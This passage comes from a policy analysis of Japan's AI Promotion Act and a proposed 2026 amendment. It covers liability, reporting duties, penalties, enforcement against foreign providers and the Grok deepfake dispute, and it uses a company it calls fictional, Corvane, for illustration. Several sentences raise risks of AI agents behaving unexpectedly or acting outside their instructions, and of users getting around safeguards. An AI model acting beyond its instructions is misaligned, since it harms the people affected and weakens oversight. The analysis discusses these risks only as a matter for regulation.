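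A defender of the Act could answer that a company has little to fear from misjudging a law without penalties. The more important uncertainty probably comes from other laws, such as those on copyright, privacy and product safety, and guidelines can explain these sooner than the Diet can amend them. Nakayama's argument therefore supports clearer rules in general, but it does not show that Japan needs duties on frontier developers, and he does not propose any.

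His second criticism is that the Act does not settle whether the researcher, the business or the owner is responsible if a product that uses AI injures someone. Fukuoka told the panel in June that unclear responsibility was discouraging Japanese companies from using AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

According to Jiji Press in *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026), the government later asked a separate group of twelve experts, led by George Shishido, to consider AI liability. The group first met on 24 November 2026 and hopes to report as early as June 2027. One of its examples is an AI agent that buys the wrong item or fails to cancel a hotel booking. Clear liability would give the responsible party a reason to take care, without requiring officials to write detailed safety standards.

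Liability is less effective against the gravest dangers. A victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any developer can pay. Fukuoka suggested in September 2025 that Japan consider a compensation fund, which could help victims even when the responsible company cannot pay. On its own, the fund would not make developers more careful.

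Nakayama also thought that ministries might work separately, because the Act did not do enough to make them cooperate. Overall, though, he considered the Act worthwhile, since it gives the state a legal basis for acting and may lead to changes in industry-specific laws.

### The June 2026 opinion on regulatory reform

People whose main concern was economic growth also argued for stricter enforcement. On 29 June 2026, seven members of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, a government advisory body, published *成長戦略の実現に向けたAI時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*. The seven, who included Takafumi Ochiai (落合孝文) and Makiko Nakamuro (中室牧子), wrote that reform should modernise rules rather than simply loosen them, which included creating new rules and tightening old ones where the risk required it.

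They were concerned about unequal treatment. Some services reach Japanese users through large foreign chatbots before anyone has properly checked whether those services comply with Japanese law, while companies that seek clarity can wait years for an answer. Even under the government's "sandbox", which lets a company test a new service under relaxed rules, approval takes about eight months on average. For some products, the company needs a trial to show the product is safe, but the ministry wants evidence of safety before allowing one.

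Ochiai and colleagues wanted ministries to specify results more often and methods less often. A detailed rule might require Corvane, the fictional Toronto company, to test a model for six weeks. A rule based on results would require that the model not help a novice write a working computer virus, and let Corvane decide how to achieve this. This is close to the 2024 draft's co-regulation, except that the state would set a result it could check.

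The seven members argued that enforcement matters more when companies can choose how to meet a standard, because the state then has to check whether they have met it and act if they have not. They thought Japan's enforcement in digital technology and AI was not necessarily adequate by international standards, and called for better sanctions and more capacity to apply them, partly so that all companies would compete on equal terms.

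Part of their opinion could also support a more voluntary approach. They suggested giving more legal certainty to companies that follow the government's AI guidelines, which could encourage companies to follow them without threats. This would matter most to companies worried about breaking the law. It would do little to change how the services criticised in the opinion behave, since those services started without settling the legal questions.

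The opinion does not propose duties for frontier developers. Most of its examples involve existing laws for particular activities, such as humanoid robots on public roads, medical AI and recruitment. The only frontier model it names is Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company launched and suspended within days. A footnote cites this as an example of how quickly conditions can change. The opinion's general argument about results and enforcement could apply to frontier models, but only if officials could reliably measure whether a model was safe enough.

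Murakami had addressed this difficulty in April, when she said that J-AISI should develop Japan's own yardsticks for AI in each field, and that the state needed to be able to measure AI and defend people against systems that threatened them. She wanted J-AISI to work with companies and the ministries that supervise them to decide what was acceptable. The technology changed too quickly, she said, for it to act only as an outside inspector applying fixed rules. She thought this approach was especially important for AI in particular industries. It would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single supervising ministry.

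At the panel's meeting on 26 June, Ikegai had asked for a group to concentrate on reviewing the Act and related laws. Yutaka Matsuo, the chair, then announced a new working group on AI legislation, citing the growing risks from AI and cyberattacks, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府).

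## The November 2026 outline of duties backed by orders and penalties

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) brought penalties back into Japan's AI policy. In April 2026, its AI and web3 subcommittee drafted proposals for the government to consider adding penalties to the AI Promotion Act. By the end of November, officials had included them in the outline of an amendment, although they were concerned about different dangers from the party.

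### The party's request

The subcommittee was mainly concerned about deepfakes and copyright, according to a report on the draft proposals published by the Japanese daily Yomiuri on 23 April and relayed by the South Korean newspaper Asia Today. The subcommittee complained that foreign AI services kept producing images and videos resembling Japanese anime and manga characters. It wanted companies to explain how they prevented this and what data they had used for training, and officials to investigate services that repeatedly infringed copyright.

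The subcommittee argued that without penalties, the government had few ways to make a company answer. It therefore asked for more effective measures, including penalties, for companies that ignored requests for reports. It noted that the European Union penalizes companies for refusing to supply information, and feared that Japan would get less information than Europe did. The volunteers behind the 2024 draft had made much the same argument about safety incidents.

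Under this narrow request, the state would have punished a company for refusing to answer questions about a manga character, but not for imitating the character. In Asia Today's account, the subcommittee did not ask for mandatory safety tests or a special class of developers. It combined the request with plans to support Japanese AI for self-driving cars and the domestic development of robot parts and chips.

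The subcommittee's white paper followed on 19 May. In it, the LDP (自民党) called for a shift from debating how strict regulation should be to designing trust. That idea is compatible with penalties, since people may trust a company more if it must answer the state's questions, but the idea could equally support certification or voluntary disclosure.

### From a promise of review to an outline

The government was then revising its AI Basic Plan, about six months after adopting the first version. According to The Nation's *Japan seeks global alliance with developers to curb AI risks*, officials had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when they warned of cyberattacks in the June draft. In the revised plan of July, the government promised to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act. This added little in law, because the Act's review clause already required the government to examine how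 the Act was working, but the new working group meant that people would be assigned to the review.

The working group first met on 28 October, less than fourteen months after the Act took full effect. Officials wrote in its founding paper that people increasingly feared a high-performance AI might be misused or behave unexpectedly and put lives in serious danger. Three of the seven members listed in Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞) had helped write the 2024 draft: Naoto Ikegai, Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura. The minutes do not name the speakers, so it is hard to tell how much the three influenced the result.

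Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the first meeting that a simple choice between tightening and loosening regulation was no longer enough. On 9 November, before the group had agreed on anything, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international AI security conference hosted by the French government that Japan would review the Act and related systems. She did not promise penalties.

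Officials presented their first proposal two days later. They divided AI by performance and risks by type, which gave four combinations. They found a strong need for hard law only for specific risks from AI above a certain level of performance. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with the other three combinations. Companies in the hard-law category would have to take safety measures and report to the state, which could recommend improvements and, if necessary, issue orders backed by penalties.

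On 18 November, officials circulated a draft outline to the members without holding a meeting. They divided reporting into reports of serious harm and answers to the state's demands, and gave the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) a larger role. They also wrote that regulating the development or use of AI as such would be inappropriate, and that Japan did not need to change its policy of promoting AI. The amendment would therefore add an exception to the 2025 Act and leave its general approach in place.

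The working group received the outline on 27 November 2026, a month after its first meeting. The study group had taken six months to finish its report in 2025, but it had to consider nearly every risk of AI, while the working group concentrated on a few.

### Which services the outline covers

Infobae, an Argentine news site, published the most detailed press account of the November 2026 outline. Most of its content comes from the website Startup Fortune and some details come from Nikkei and Seoul Economic Daily, so a few of the points below rest on a single newspaper's report.

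The new duties would apply to a provider only if its service met two conditions. First, the service would have to be high-performance and capable of causing widespread harm to society. The outline mentions the computation used in training as one possible measure, but neither it nor the draft of 18 November gives a threshold. In that draft, officials had described the test as whether the AI could play a central role in causing serious harm, and had considered leaving out services that were low-risk by design, such as those built for one narrow purpose.

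The second test is whether the service has enough users in Japan to pose a risk, though the outline sets no number. The outline would exclude services with no expected users in Japan and no other connection to the country. It would cover foreign companies on the same terms as Japanese ones, which officials had treated as obvious in the earlier draft. Officials had also said that use in Japan should count because a company must be able to recognise that it has a duty under Japanese law.

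The number of users is a reasonable guide to whether a company ought to know about Japanese law, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's service is. One skilled user may be enough for a cyberattack, and an attacker abroad could use a service with no Japanese customers to attack a hospital in Osaka. The test probably reflects what Japan can enforce more than which services are dangerous.

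The test also raises a problem for a company like Corvane, the fictional Toronto developer whose model runs inside a Japanese company's office assistant. Corvane may have only one customer in Japan while thousands of people use its model every day. Officials wanted the upstream provider to take the safety measures, so it would make sense to count those people as Corvane's users, but that rule would have to be written into a bill.

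The outline names no companies. Jiji Press inferred that officials had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, while Seoul Economic Daily also mentioned Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### What providers would have to do

The main duty would be to block answers that help people carry out cyberattacks or create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. This comes closer to requiring a result than the 2024 draft did, which required a company to have arrangements for testing its model. No provider can block every dangerous answer, because users keep finding ways around safeguards, and some of what helps an attacker also helps the people who repair flaws. A bill would need to specify whether a provider breaks the law whenever a harmful answer gets through, or only when it fails to take adequate precautions. In the draft of 18 November, officials referred to a duty to take measures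 to ensure safety, which suggests the second, more workable reading.

Blocking answers mainly addresses misuse. Officials had also listed unexpected AI behavior as a danger, and filtering answers does little to stop an AI agent from causing damage while carrying out a harmless request. The government could cover such cases in its guidelines, for example by asking providers to limit what an agent can do without a person's approval.

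Providers would also have to notify the state when they detect serious harm or a concrete risk of it. This duty seems to apply whatever the cause, so it could cover accidents as well as attacks. Reporting risks would also let the state learn of a danger before anyone is hurt, provided the company recognises it and is willing to report it.

A further duty is less certain, because Infobae attributes it only to Seoul Economic Daily. Providers would have to check the identity or attributes of people who use AI that is highly capable of cyberattacks. Attributes could presumably include employer or profession. A provider could then give its most powerful tools to security specialists and a weaker version to everyone else. Criminals could still steal or borrow an account, and honest users would have to hand over personal information, so such checks are easier to justify for a specialised hacking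 tool than for an ordinary chatbot.

The government would put the technical details into guidelines that it could revise as models change. This would be faster than amending the statute, which the Diet could not do every time a new model appeared. But the Diet would vote on the duties without knowing exactly what companies had to do, and companies might not know either until the guidelines came out.

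### From recommendation to penalty

Suppose officials learn that Corvane's model gives people working instructions for breaking into hospital computers. Under the outline, the government would first recommend that Corvane fix the problem. Corvane could comply or explain why the recommendation was mistaken. If it ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, the government could order it to act, and Corvane would face a penalty only if it disobeyed the order. The government could also demand a report whenever it needed information, and penalise Corvane for refusing.

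The penalties are indirect. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞), officials ruled out direct penalties in the 18 November draft for what companies do, or fail to do, in researching and using AI.

This arrangement answers one of the arguments in the 2025 Interim Report, that a law with penalties needs precise wording and takes a long time to prepare. If the state can punish a company only for disobeying a specific order, the general duty can be fairly broad, because the company learns exactly what it must do before it risks a penalty. But the company then has less reason to take precautions before officials notice a problem.

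The texts do not make clear whether a company could be punished for concealing an incident. Officials' list of what the law should contain included penalties for breaching "reporting duties", which covered both reports of serious harm and answers to the state's demands. On that reading, the state could punish Corvane for keeping quiet about an attack. But when officials explained indirect penalties, they mentioned only companies that refuse a demand or do not follow a recommendation, and Infobae's account of the later outline similarly limits penalties to disobeying an order or a request for a report. On this reading, Corvane could hide an attack without being punished until officials heard of it from someone else and asked. The bill ought to settle this point, because a duty to report incidents is most useful when officials do not already know about them.

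The sequence of steps could also be too slow in an emergency. If attackers were already using Corvane's model against hospitals, officials would not want to wait while the company considered a recommendation. At the working group's first meeting, a member raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake. The outline's sequence, as Infobae describes it, includes no emergency orders. A bill could add them for a short list of grave cases and keep the normal sequence for everything else.

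### The fine, prison, inspections and deadlines

Nikkei reported that fines could reach ¥100 million, about $627,000. According to Infobae, the outline contains no figure and says only that the government should set the level with reference to Japan's other digital laws. For comparison, officials had told the working group that American state laws allow civil penalties of up to $1 million, and that the EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

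It is also unclear whether anyone could go to prison. The draft of 18 November did not specify the kind of penalty, and Shiozaki spoke afterwards only of indirect sanctions in some cases. The reference to other digital laws does not rule prison out. Under Japan's privacy law, for instance, a company that disobeys certain orders faces a fine of up to ¥100 million, and the individual responsible can be imprisoned for up to a year.

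According to Nikkei, officials might inspect the premises of companies with weak safeguards, but under the outline the government would first assess whether it needs such a power. If it creates one, it would limit it and protect trade secrets. J-AISI could carry out technical investigations and learn a good deal without visiting companies, because its staff can test from Tokyo how a service responds to dangerous requests. They would be more likely to need access to a company's premises or internal records to check how it investigates incidents or who can change its safeguards.

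The outline leaves the deadline for reporting an incident open and cites two American examples. California generally allows 15 days, while laws in New York and Illinois that are due to take effect in 2027 allow 72 hours. A company may know only that something has gone wrong after three days, but that may be enough for officials to warn hospitals or power companies. The company can explain the incident better after 15 days, though any attack may be over by then. Japan could require a short notice first and a full report later. It would also have to define when the reporting period starts, since a company could otherwise spend weeks confirming an incident before the period began.

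### Comparison with the 2024 draft

The table compares the main provisions of the 2024 draft and the November 2026 outline.

| | 2024 draft | November 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Foundation model developers that the state designates by scale and purpose | Providers of high-performance AI services with enough users in Japan, including foreign providers |
| **Duties** | Arrangements for seven things, including safety testing and the security of unreleased weights | Blocking help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; reportedly, identity checks for some users |
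| **Who writes the standards** | Companies or industry associations | The government, in guidelines |
| **Reporting** | Regular reports on compliance, and sharing of risk information | Notice of serious harm or a concrete risk of it, and answers to the state's demands |
| **Inspection** | After a failure to meet duties or an incident | Need for the power still to be assessed |
| **Penalties** | Surcharges or criminal penalties for breaching reporting duties or orders; one summary also includes other duties | Indirect penalties, with no amount set |

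The November 2026 outline returns to the central idea of the 2024 draft. The law would place safety duties on a small group of companies, and the state could demand information, issue orders and punish refusal. The two texts are closer on penalties than their histories suggest, because officials have now openly adopted a limit similar to the one Atsumi & Sakai read into the earlier draft.

The published accounts of the outline omit several duties from earlier proposals. According to these accounts, providers do not have to protect unreleased weights, pay for research on social risks, publish their models' limits, invite outsiders to report flaws or send in regular reports, and the state would not publish an annual assessment of each company. Some of these omissions are easy to defend. Officials would have struggled to enforce the research duty, for example. Dropping the duty to protect weights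 is more serious, because the duty to block dangerous answers would not help once someone had stolen the model. Officials could treat security as one of the necessary safety measures, but the accounts do not mention security.

Moving the duties from developers to providers has a similar effect, because on a natural reading a company that keeps a dangerous model for its own use would have none. The outline, as reported, therefore leaves much of the development stage without rules.

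The 2024 draft gave the private sector an explicit role in setting the standards, which BSA (2024) welcomed. The outline would shift control to the government, which would write the guidelines. Companies would presumably influence them through consultation. This solves one problem with the earlier draft, under which Corvane could have written itself a standard of one week's testing. It also demands more of officials, who would need enough technical knowledge to define good safeguards. That need makes the proposed expansion of J-AISI easier to understand.

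The identity checks and the test of use in Japan are the clearest additions, although the 2024 group had considered limiting its law to models used in services offered in Japan. The outline also lists specific dangers, where the 2024 draft referred only to "particularly high-risk areas". The list makes the duties clearer but omits the problems that prompted the LDP subcommittee's proposals in April. Officials want to handle individual fields such as copyright through existing laws and guidelines. Unless the new power to demand reports extends to those fields, a foreign company could still ignore questions about anime characters without a penalty.

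### Objections during the review

In Nihon Jiji Shimbun's (日本時事新聞) account of the first meeting, nobody rejected binding rules altogether. One member thought that Article 16 of the Act, under which the state gathers information, worked only in some cases, and that Japan might have reached the stage of requiring certain disclosures by law. Another questioned whether officials could use the article to ask for a report when harm was likely but had not yet happened, since its provision on analysing cases assumes that someone has already infringed people's rights.

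Other members did not want an AI law to take over risks that privacy rules and industry statutes could handle, and they warned that companies would become too cautious if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. The outline deals well with the first concern because it covers only a few grave dangers. It has not yet dealt with the second, since it sets no threshold for performance or number of users. A company near the boundary would have to wait for the bill, or perhaps the guidelines, to find out whether the law applied to it.

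On 11 November, the group heard from six companies: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been a witness before the study group in 2024, so officials now had a better chance to hear from the companies most likely to be covered. The published papers show that these companies do not share a single position. (The Cabinet Office has kept those of OpenAI and Sakana AI private.)

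Anthropic, which the law would probably cover, told the group that voluntary action by developers was not enough. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞), the company supported clear rules limited to developers of the most advanced models, with government supervision. It wanted the law to require reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. The outline would require the incident reports but, as far as the published accounts show, not the risk reports. A company that already writes regular risk reports would have little extra work to do and might welcome a rule that made its competitors do the same. The proposal also has merit, because a regular report can reveal a weakness before it causes an incident.

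Google was more cautious. It advised against rigid rules and asked the government not to impose duties that companies must meet before offering a model. It also wanted incident reports to be limited to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan and to be compatible with existing reports on cyber incidents. Officials had promised to avoid duplicate procedures, but the outline would require reports of concrete risks as well as actual damage. Requiring reports of risks seems better for dangers as grave as a biological attack, where a report after the damage would come too late. Google's concern is more persuasive for minor faults, and a clear definition of "serious" could exclude those.

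Anthropic wanted the rules to cover only frontier developers, while Google said that safety standards should apply to every company, regardless of its size, its country or whether it publishes its models' weights. A rule for everyone would cover a small provider with a dangerous model, but it would also place duties on many companies whose models could do little harm.

SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, mainly feared that domestic companies would carry most of the burden if the law did not cover services run from abroad. It also asked the state to demand only the information it needed. Officials accepted both points in principle by including foreign services and promising to take care with trade secrets, but they offered less on how they would enforce the law abroad.

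Both Anthropic and Google wanted Japan to fit its rules to existing ones. Anthropic proposed that one evaluation and one report should satisfy several countries, and that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process should count towards a legal duty in Japan. This would save companies work, but officials would have to make sure that a report written for publication had enough detail for a regulator, since companies have good reasons to leave security weaknesses out of a public document.

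### The route to a bill

Officials will need to decide which services the law covers before the planned public consultation and the submission of a bill to the 2027 ordinary Diet session, because companies can hardly comment on the cost of a duty without knowing whether it would apply to them. Officials could leave more of the technical detail until later, since the government intends to put it into guidelines.

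The separate panel on AI liability will probably still be working when the Diet considers the bill. It aims to report in June 2027 at the earliest, around when the ordinary session normally ends. The Diet may therefore have to vote on how the state should supervise providers before it knows who would compensate victims when supervision fails.

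## Can Japan get information from foreign developers without compulsion?

Under the November 2026 outline, the state would punish companies that refuse to report or disobey an order. The case for these penalties therefore depends on how foreign developers respond to voluntary requests for information.

The study group expected a statute to influence companies even without a penalty. A company that wants Japanese customers has a commercial reason to answer the government. Article 7 of the AI Promotion Act also obliges such a company to cooperate, and officials can tell the public if it does not. The company might also speak more freely to officials who cannot punish it.

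The volunteers behind the 2024 draft and, in 2026, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party both feared that developers would answer first to governments with legal powers over them. In *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), the English edition of its May white paper, the party told the Cabinet Office to actively use Article 16 for now, and to consider penalties for companies that ignored requests in bad faith. It also asked officials to keep examining an idea from the 2024 draft, that companies whose AI had become important social infrastructure should report on their safety arrangements.

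According to VOV, Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister at the Cabinet Office, similarly said the provisions in the November outline were meant to let the state gather enough information about AI when necessary or in an emergency.

Both sides could be right, but about different kinds of information. A company risks little by describing a safety policy it has already published, but it could lose a great deal by admitting, days after a cyberattack, that it had known about the weakness the attackers used.

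### Two disputes about images

The first dispute concerned a foreign company's video generator, which produced material resembling famous Japanese works. The Liberal Democratic Party's white paper does not name the company, but the description fits OpenAI's Sora 2, released in autumn 2025. In the same passage, the party acknowledged that requests from the government or the party had sometimes led foreign companies to make some improvements.

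This is fairly good evidence that requests can work, because it comes from a party that was arguing for penalties. It is less clear how much the requests achieved, because the party didn't say what the companies changed or how long they took. It also noted that copyright lawsuits were frequent abroad, so the companies had other reasons to be careful.

A company can also improve its service without revealing anything, for example by blocking pictures of a cartoon character while refusing to say whether it trained its model on the cartoon. The party apparently wanted more than blocking, since it asked the Cabinet Office to seek explanations and reports on training data from services that often produced infringing material.

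The second dispute, in January 2026, concerned Grok, an AI chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network X. People were using it to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Japanese officials sent X written questions about how it prevented AI images from violating people's privacy and likeness rights, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026). The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026) reported on 16 January that Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the government had also asked for immediate improvements and had received no response. Kwaak (2026), in *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action*, called this Japan's sternest warning yet and quoted a threat of "all possible measures".

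Other authorities were pressing the same companies that month. Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026) reports the British step in the table, and Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General issued cease and desist letter to xAI* reports the Californian one. The lawyer Takashi Nakazaki (中崎尚) describes the European step in *ヨーロッパ・オセアニアの最新法制度動向* (2026), and Invezz reported the restrictions in Asia.

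| Authority | January 2026 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | By 5 January | Asked X and xAI what they had done to meet their legal duties to users |
| Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines | By 16 January | Restricted access to Grok |
| Japan | By 16 January | Sent written questions and asked for immediate improvements |
| Attorney General of California | 16 January | Demanded that xAI immediately stop creating and publishing sexualised images |
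| European Commission | 26 January | Acted under the Digital Services Act |

X's silence is weak evidence for penalties, because officials were still waiting for a reply when Onoda spoke, and X may only have been late. It is also hard to credit Japan with any later improvement. Reuters reported that a statement from Grok on 2 January had already admitted lapses in its safeguards and promised urgent fixes, and by mid-January several governments with stronger powers were putting pressure on X.

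The case does show that the Japanese government had little to threaten X with under the AI Promotion Act. Ofcom could investigate whether X was breaking the law, and California could order xAI to stop. If X ignored Japan, the Act only allowed officials to give it guidance and inform the public, who already knew about the images. For anything harsher, they would have needed another law that applied.

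We can learn little from either dispute about the dangers that the November outline covers. Anyone could see the images, so officials knew what to ask about and could check for themselves whether the company had fixed the problem. But they might never learn that a model could help someone attack a power station unless the developer told them. If Japan struggles to get answers about the images, it will probably find it harder to get answers about hidden weaknesses. Even if companies cooperate well over the images, they may be less open about hidden weaknesses.

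### The reported refusals

The most direct evidence of refusals is a reported admission in the November outline that some providers had not cooperated. This evidence is third-hand, because Infobae took it from Startup Fortune's description of the outline. Infobae does not name the companies, say how many there were, or explain what officials had asked.

"Some providers" could mean a frontier developer that refused to discuss a serious incident, which would be a strong reason for new powers over the largest companies. It could also mean a few small image services that never answered an email. That would be a reason to strengthen Article 16 in general, but the outline's penalties would probably not cover services that small.

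Other reports suggest that officials consider refusal a real problem. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, relaying the Japanese newspaper Mainichi in *일본, AI 안전 의무 법제화 추진* (2026), wrote that the penalties were aimed at companies that ignore government requests to correct a serious threat. Jiji Press wrote that the state's authority under the present Act was "said to be weak". These reports explain why the government wants the power, but they give no other example of a company that refused. They may also all reflect the views of the officials preparing the amendment.

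Even so, if the admission is accurate, the study group was too optimistic about a statute without penalties, because the statute did not work on every company officials approached.

### What companies have offered without compulsion

Companies that did cooperate are better documented. The Japan AI Safety Institute counted 25 sets of answers to the Hiroshima AI Process questionnaire. These show that many organisations will describe their safety practices publicly without being legally required to.

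These reports are useful for comparing companies' policies but are a poor test of what would happen in an emergency. The companies chose to take part, saw the questions in advance and knew the public would read the answers. After an attack, officials would need quick, confidential answers to questions nobody had prepared for. The count also omits the companies that never took part, which are the ones that worry supporters of penalties.

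Several large developers also gave the working group their views. OpenAI's paper remains private, which suggests that a company may tell officials things it would not tell the public. But a company has an interest in talking to officials while they are writing rules for it, and it may be less forthcoming once the rules are finished.

A voluntary code on intellectual property will provide another test. Jiji Press reported in *ＡＩ事業者は学習データ開示* (2026) that a government panel broadly approved the draft on 18 August. The code encourages companies that develop or provide generative AI, including foreign companies that serve Japan, to publish information about their training data and how they collected it. A company that accepts the code announces this on its website and notifies the government, then either follows each provision or explains why it does not. Companies that do not accept the code do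 not have to explain why they don't follow it. The code should still make cooperation easier to measure, because anyone will be able to count the companies that accept it.

J-AISI has published guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming, but a developer can follow them without reporting its results to the institute. J-AISI can test a public service from outside, but it would need the developer's permission to test a model that the developer has withheld. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic kept its model Mythos from general release for security reasons, after the model proved able to find large numbers of unknown flaws in major software.

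The November outline would do little to change this, because a company that kept a dangerous model out of Japan would have no duty to answer questions about it. Japan would still depend on the developer's goodwill, or on a foreign government willing to share its findings. Officials therefore have reason to maintain good relations with developers even if the Diet passes the amendment.

### Whether a penalty could reach a company abroad

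The government intends to treat foreign providers the same as Japanese ones, but that is easier to write into law than to enforce. States do not normally let foreign officials serve binding orders on their territory without consent, and courts in one country rarely collect another country's criminal fines. In practice, Japan can punish a foreign company if the company has staff, property or income that Japanese authorities can reach.

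The largest developers are less of a problem. According to SBS, the Japanese subsidiaries of OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the working group's meeting of 11 November. Officials therefore know where to find them, and both companies would probably want to avoid a public conviction in a country where they are building a business. But the subsidiary might only sell the service while the American parent runs it. If the parent disobeys an order, it isn't obvious that Japan could fine the subsidiary. The bill should specify which company receives the order and which pays any fine.

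Corvane, the fictional Toronto developer, would be harder to reach, because it has no office in Japan and only one customer there, a software company. If Corvane refused to answer an official demand, a court might fine it. To collect the fine without Canada's help, the authorities would probably have to seize money the software company owed Corvane. Warning the software company might work better, because the company could move its assistant to another developer's model, and Corvane would lose its Japanese income.

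A duty to appoint a local representative, like the one in South Korea's AI law, would help. Japanese company law already has a similar rule for foreign companies that do business in Japan continuously. The published accounts of the outline mention no such rule specifically for AI providers. A representative gives officials someone to serve with an order, so the company can't claim it never received one. But the representative may be a local lawyer with no access to the model or to the people who built it.

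Japan could also block a service, as Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines did with Grok. This works even if the company has nothing in the country to seize. But it would hurt every Japanese business that relies on the service, so a threat to block a popular office tool is less credible than a threat to block an image generator. A skilled attacker could also get around the block. A power to block services does not appear in the published accounts of the outline.

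Under Japan's privacy law, a company that misused personal data could wait for an order, stop, and keep the money it had made. In April 2026 the Cabinet approved a bill to close this gap, as Jiji Press reported in *悪質業者に「課徴金」導入* (2026). Companies that repeatedly commit serious violations would have to pay the state a surcharge equal to their gains. After businesses objected that the change could discourage them from using data, the government limited the surcharge to large cases, such as when a company profits by selling the data of more than 1,000 people.

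The indirect penalties in the November outline have the same weakness, but a surcharge would be harder to design here. Officials would struggle to estimate what a company gained by keeping quiet about a flaw, whereas they can estimate what it earned by selling data.

### What a fine of ¥100 million would deter

A fine of ¥100 million, or roughly $630,000, would cost a company with annual revenue of $40 billion about eight minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would cost the same company $1.2 billion, about 1,900 times as much.

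A company deciding whether to answer would care more about the cost of answering than about how the fine compares with its revenue. Suppose Corvane would have to spend $100,000 on staff and lawyers to answer a demand, and expects an even chance of being fined the full $630,000 if it refuses. The expected fine is $315,000, so answering is cheaper. Now suppose an honest answer would reveal a weakness and force Corvane to delay a product, at a cost of $10 million. Even a certain fine would be only about a sixteenth of that, so refusing would be cheaper.

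The numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. A modest fine works best for routine questions, which most companies would probably answer anyway, and worst for the most important ones.

The same reasoning applies to orders. If the $40 billion company earned a twentieth of its revenue in Japan, a ¥100 million penalty would equal less than three hours of its sales there. Obeying an order to suspend the service for a week would lose it about $38 million in sales, so on money alone it would do better to disobey and pay the penalty.

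Repeated fines would give developers more reason to comply. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill that would charge frontier developers up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million. That is still less than a day's revenue for the $40 billion company, but the total would keep rising until it complied. Japan could adopt the same principle with smaller amounts. This would suit information demands particularly well, because officials care more about getting the information than collecting the fine.

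A small fine might also work better than its size would lead one to expect. Large companies employ compliance staff, who find a written demand with a deadline much harder to set aside than a general duty to cooperate. A public finding that a company broke Japanese law could also worry banks, hospitals and ministries that are considering its service. When an incident affects several countries, a legal deadline gives the company a reason to deal with Japan at the same time as Europe and California.

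One Asia Lawyers Group, a law firm network, warns in *日本の AI 法制* (2026) that it would be a mistake to ignore the present Act because it has no penalties, since government guidelines already set the standard of conduct in practice. Companies that follow such advice would probably answer officials even without the threat of a fine, so the fine has to influence the others.

A public finding from Japan may have little effect on a company already in open conflict with regulators. In January 2026 X and xAI faced action in Europe, California and parts of Asia, and one more finding would hardly have changed their reputation. A company threatened with a fine might also reply without being candid. A bill would therefore need to punish false or deliberately incomplete answers as well as silence, and officials would need enough technical knowledge to recognise such answers.

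Personal liability would be a stronger threat. Faisal (2026) reports in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* that individuals could face up to a year in prison, although the published accounts of the outline do not specify the kind of penalty. An executive may care more about a criminal record than about a fine equal to eight minutes of the company's revenue. But Japan could most easily prosecute the staff in Tokyo, who may have no say over the model or what headquarters discloses.

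### What would settle the question

The Cabinet Office could settle much of this by publishing a record of its requests under Article 16. The record would need to include the date and subject of each request, how long the company took to answer and what changed afterwards. It could leave out trade secrets and, if necessary, the companies' names. It would also show how many companies cooperated, which people need to know to judge how serious the reported refusals are.

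The Grok case is a more direct test of the claim that companies answer first to governments that can punish them. Britain, the European Union and Japan all dealt with X over the same images in the same month. If X gave Ofcom and the Commission earlier and fuller answers than it gave Japan, that would be good evidence for the claim. If its answers were similar, Japan's lack of penalties probably made little difference here.

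Knowing which companies refused would help most. If they have subsidiaries and many customers in Japan, a penalty could plausibly change their behaviour, and the amendment addresses the right problem. If they have neither, Japan would struggle to collect the fine, and the government would do better to invest in J-AISI's own testing and in information-sharing agreements with other governments.

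## Do existing laws and voluntary guidance cover the gravest risks?

In 2025 the Japanese government considered criminal law, industry statutes and voluntary guidelines enough for the time being. If they are enough for the gravest risks, the penalties in the November 2026 outline would add little, even if Japan could enforce them abroad.

The government's advisers had been more cautious in the Interim Report. They assumed only that existing law dealt with the risks to some extent, and left further work on AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks to the ministries. They also warned that many connected AI systems might one day support much of society, and that these systems could cause widespread disruption if they behaved unexpectedly as a group. They thought it important to address this risk but did not propose a way to do so.

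### What Japanese law does about each danger

The table shows the main laws relevant to a large cyberattack, help with biological or chemical weapons, and a model that acts outside its instructions.

| Danger | Law | Whom it addresses | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Penal Code and the law against unauthorised access | Attackers, and people who write or supply viruses | From the writing of a virus or the break-in |
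| Cyberattack | Active cyber defence law of 2025 | The state and operators of critical infrastructure | Before, during and after an attack |
| Biological or chemical weapon | Weapons bans and controls on chemicals and pathogens | People who make or hold the weapon or its ingredients | Before an attack |
| Model acting outside its instructions | Safety laws for products such as cars and medical devices | Mainly manufacturers | Before and after sale |
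| Model acting outside its instructions | Civil Code | Whoever was at fault | After the harm |

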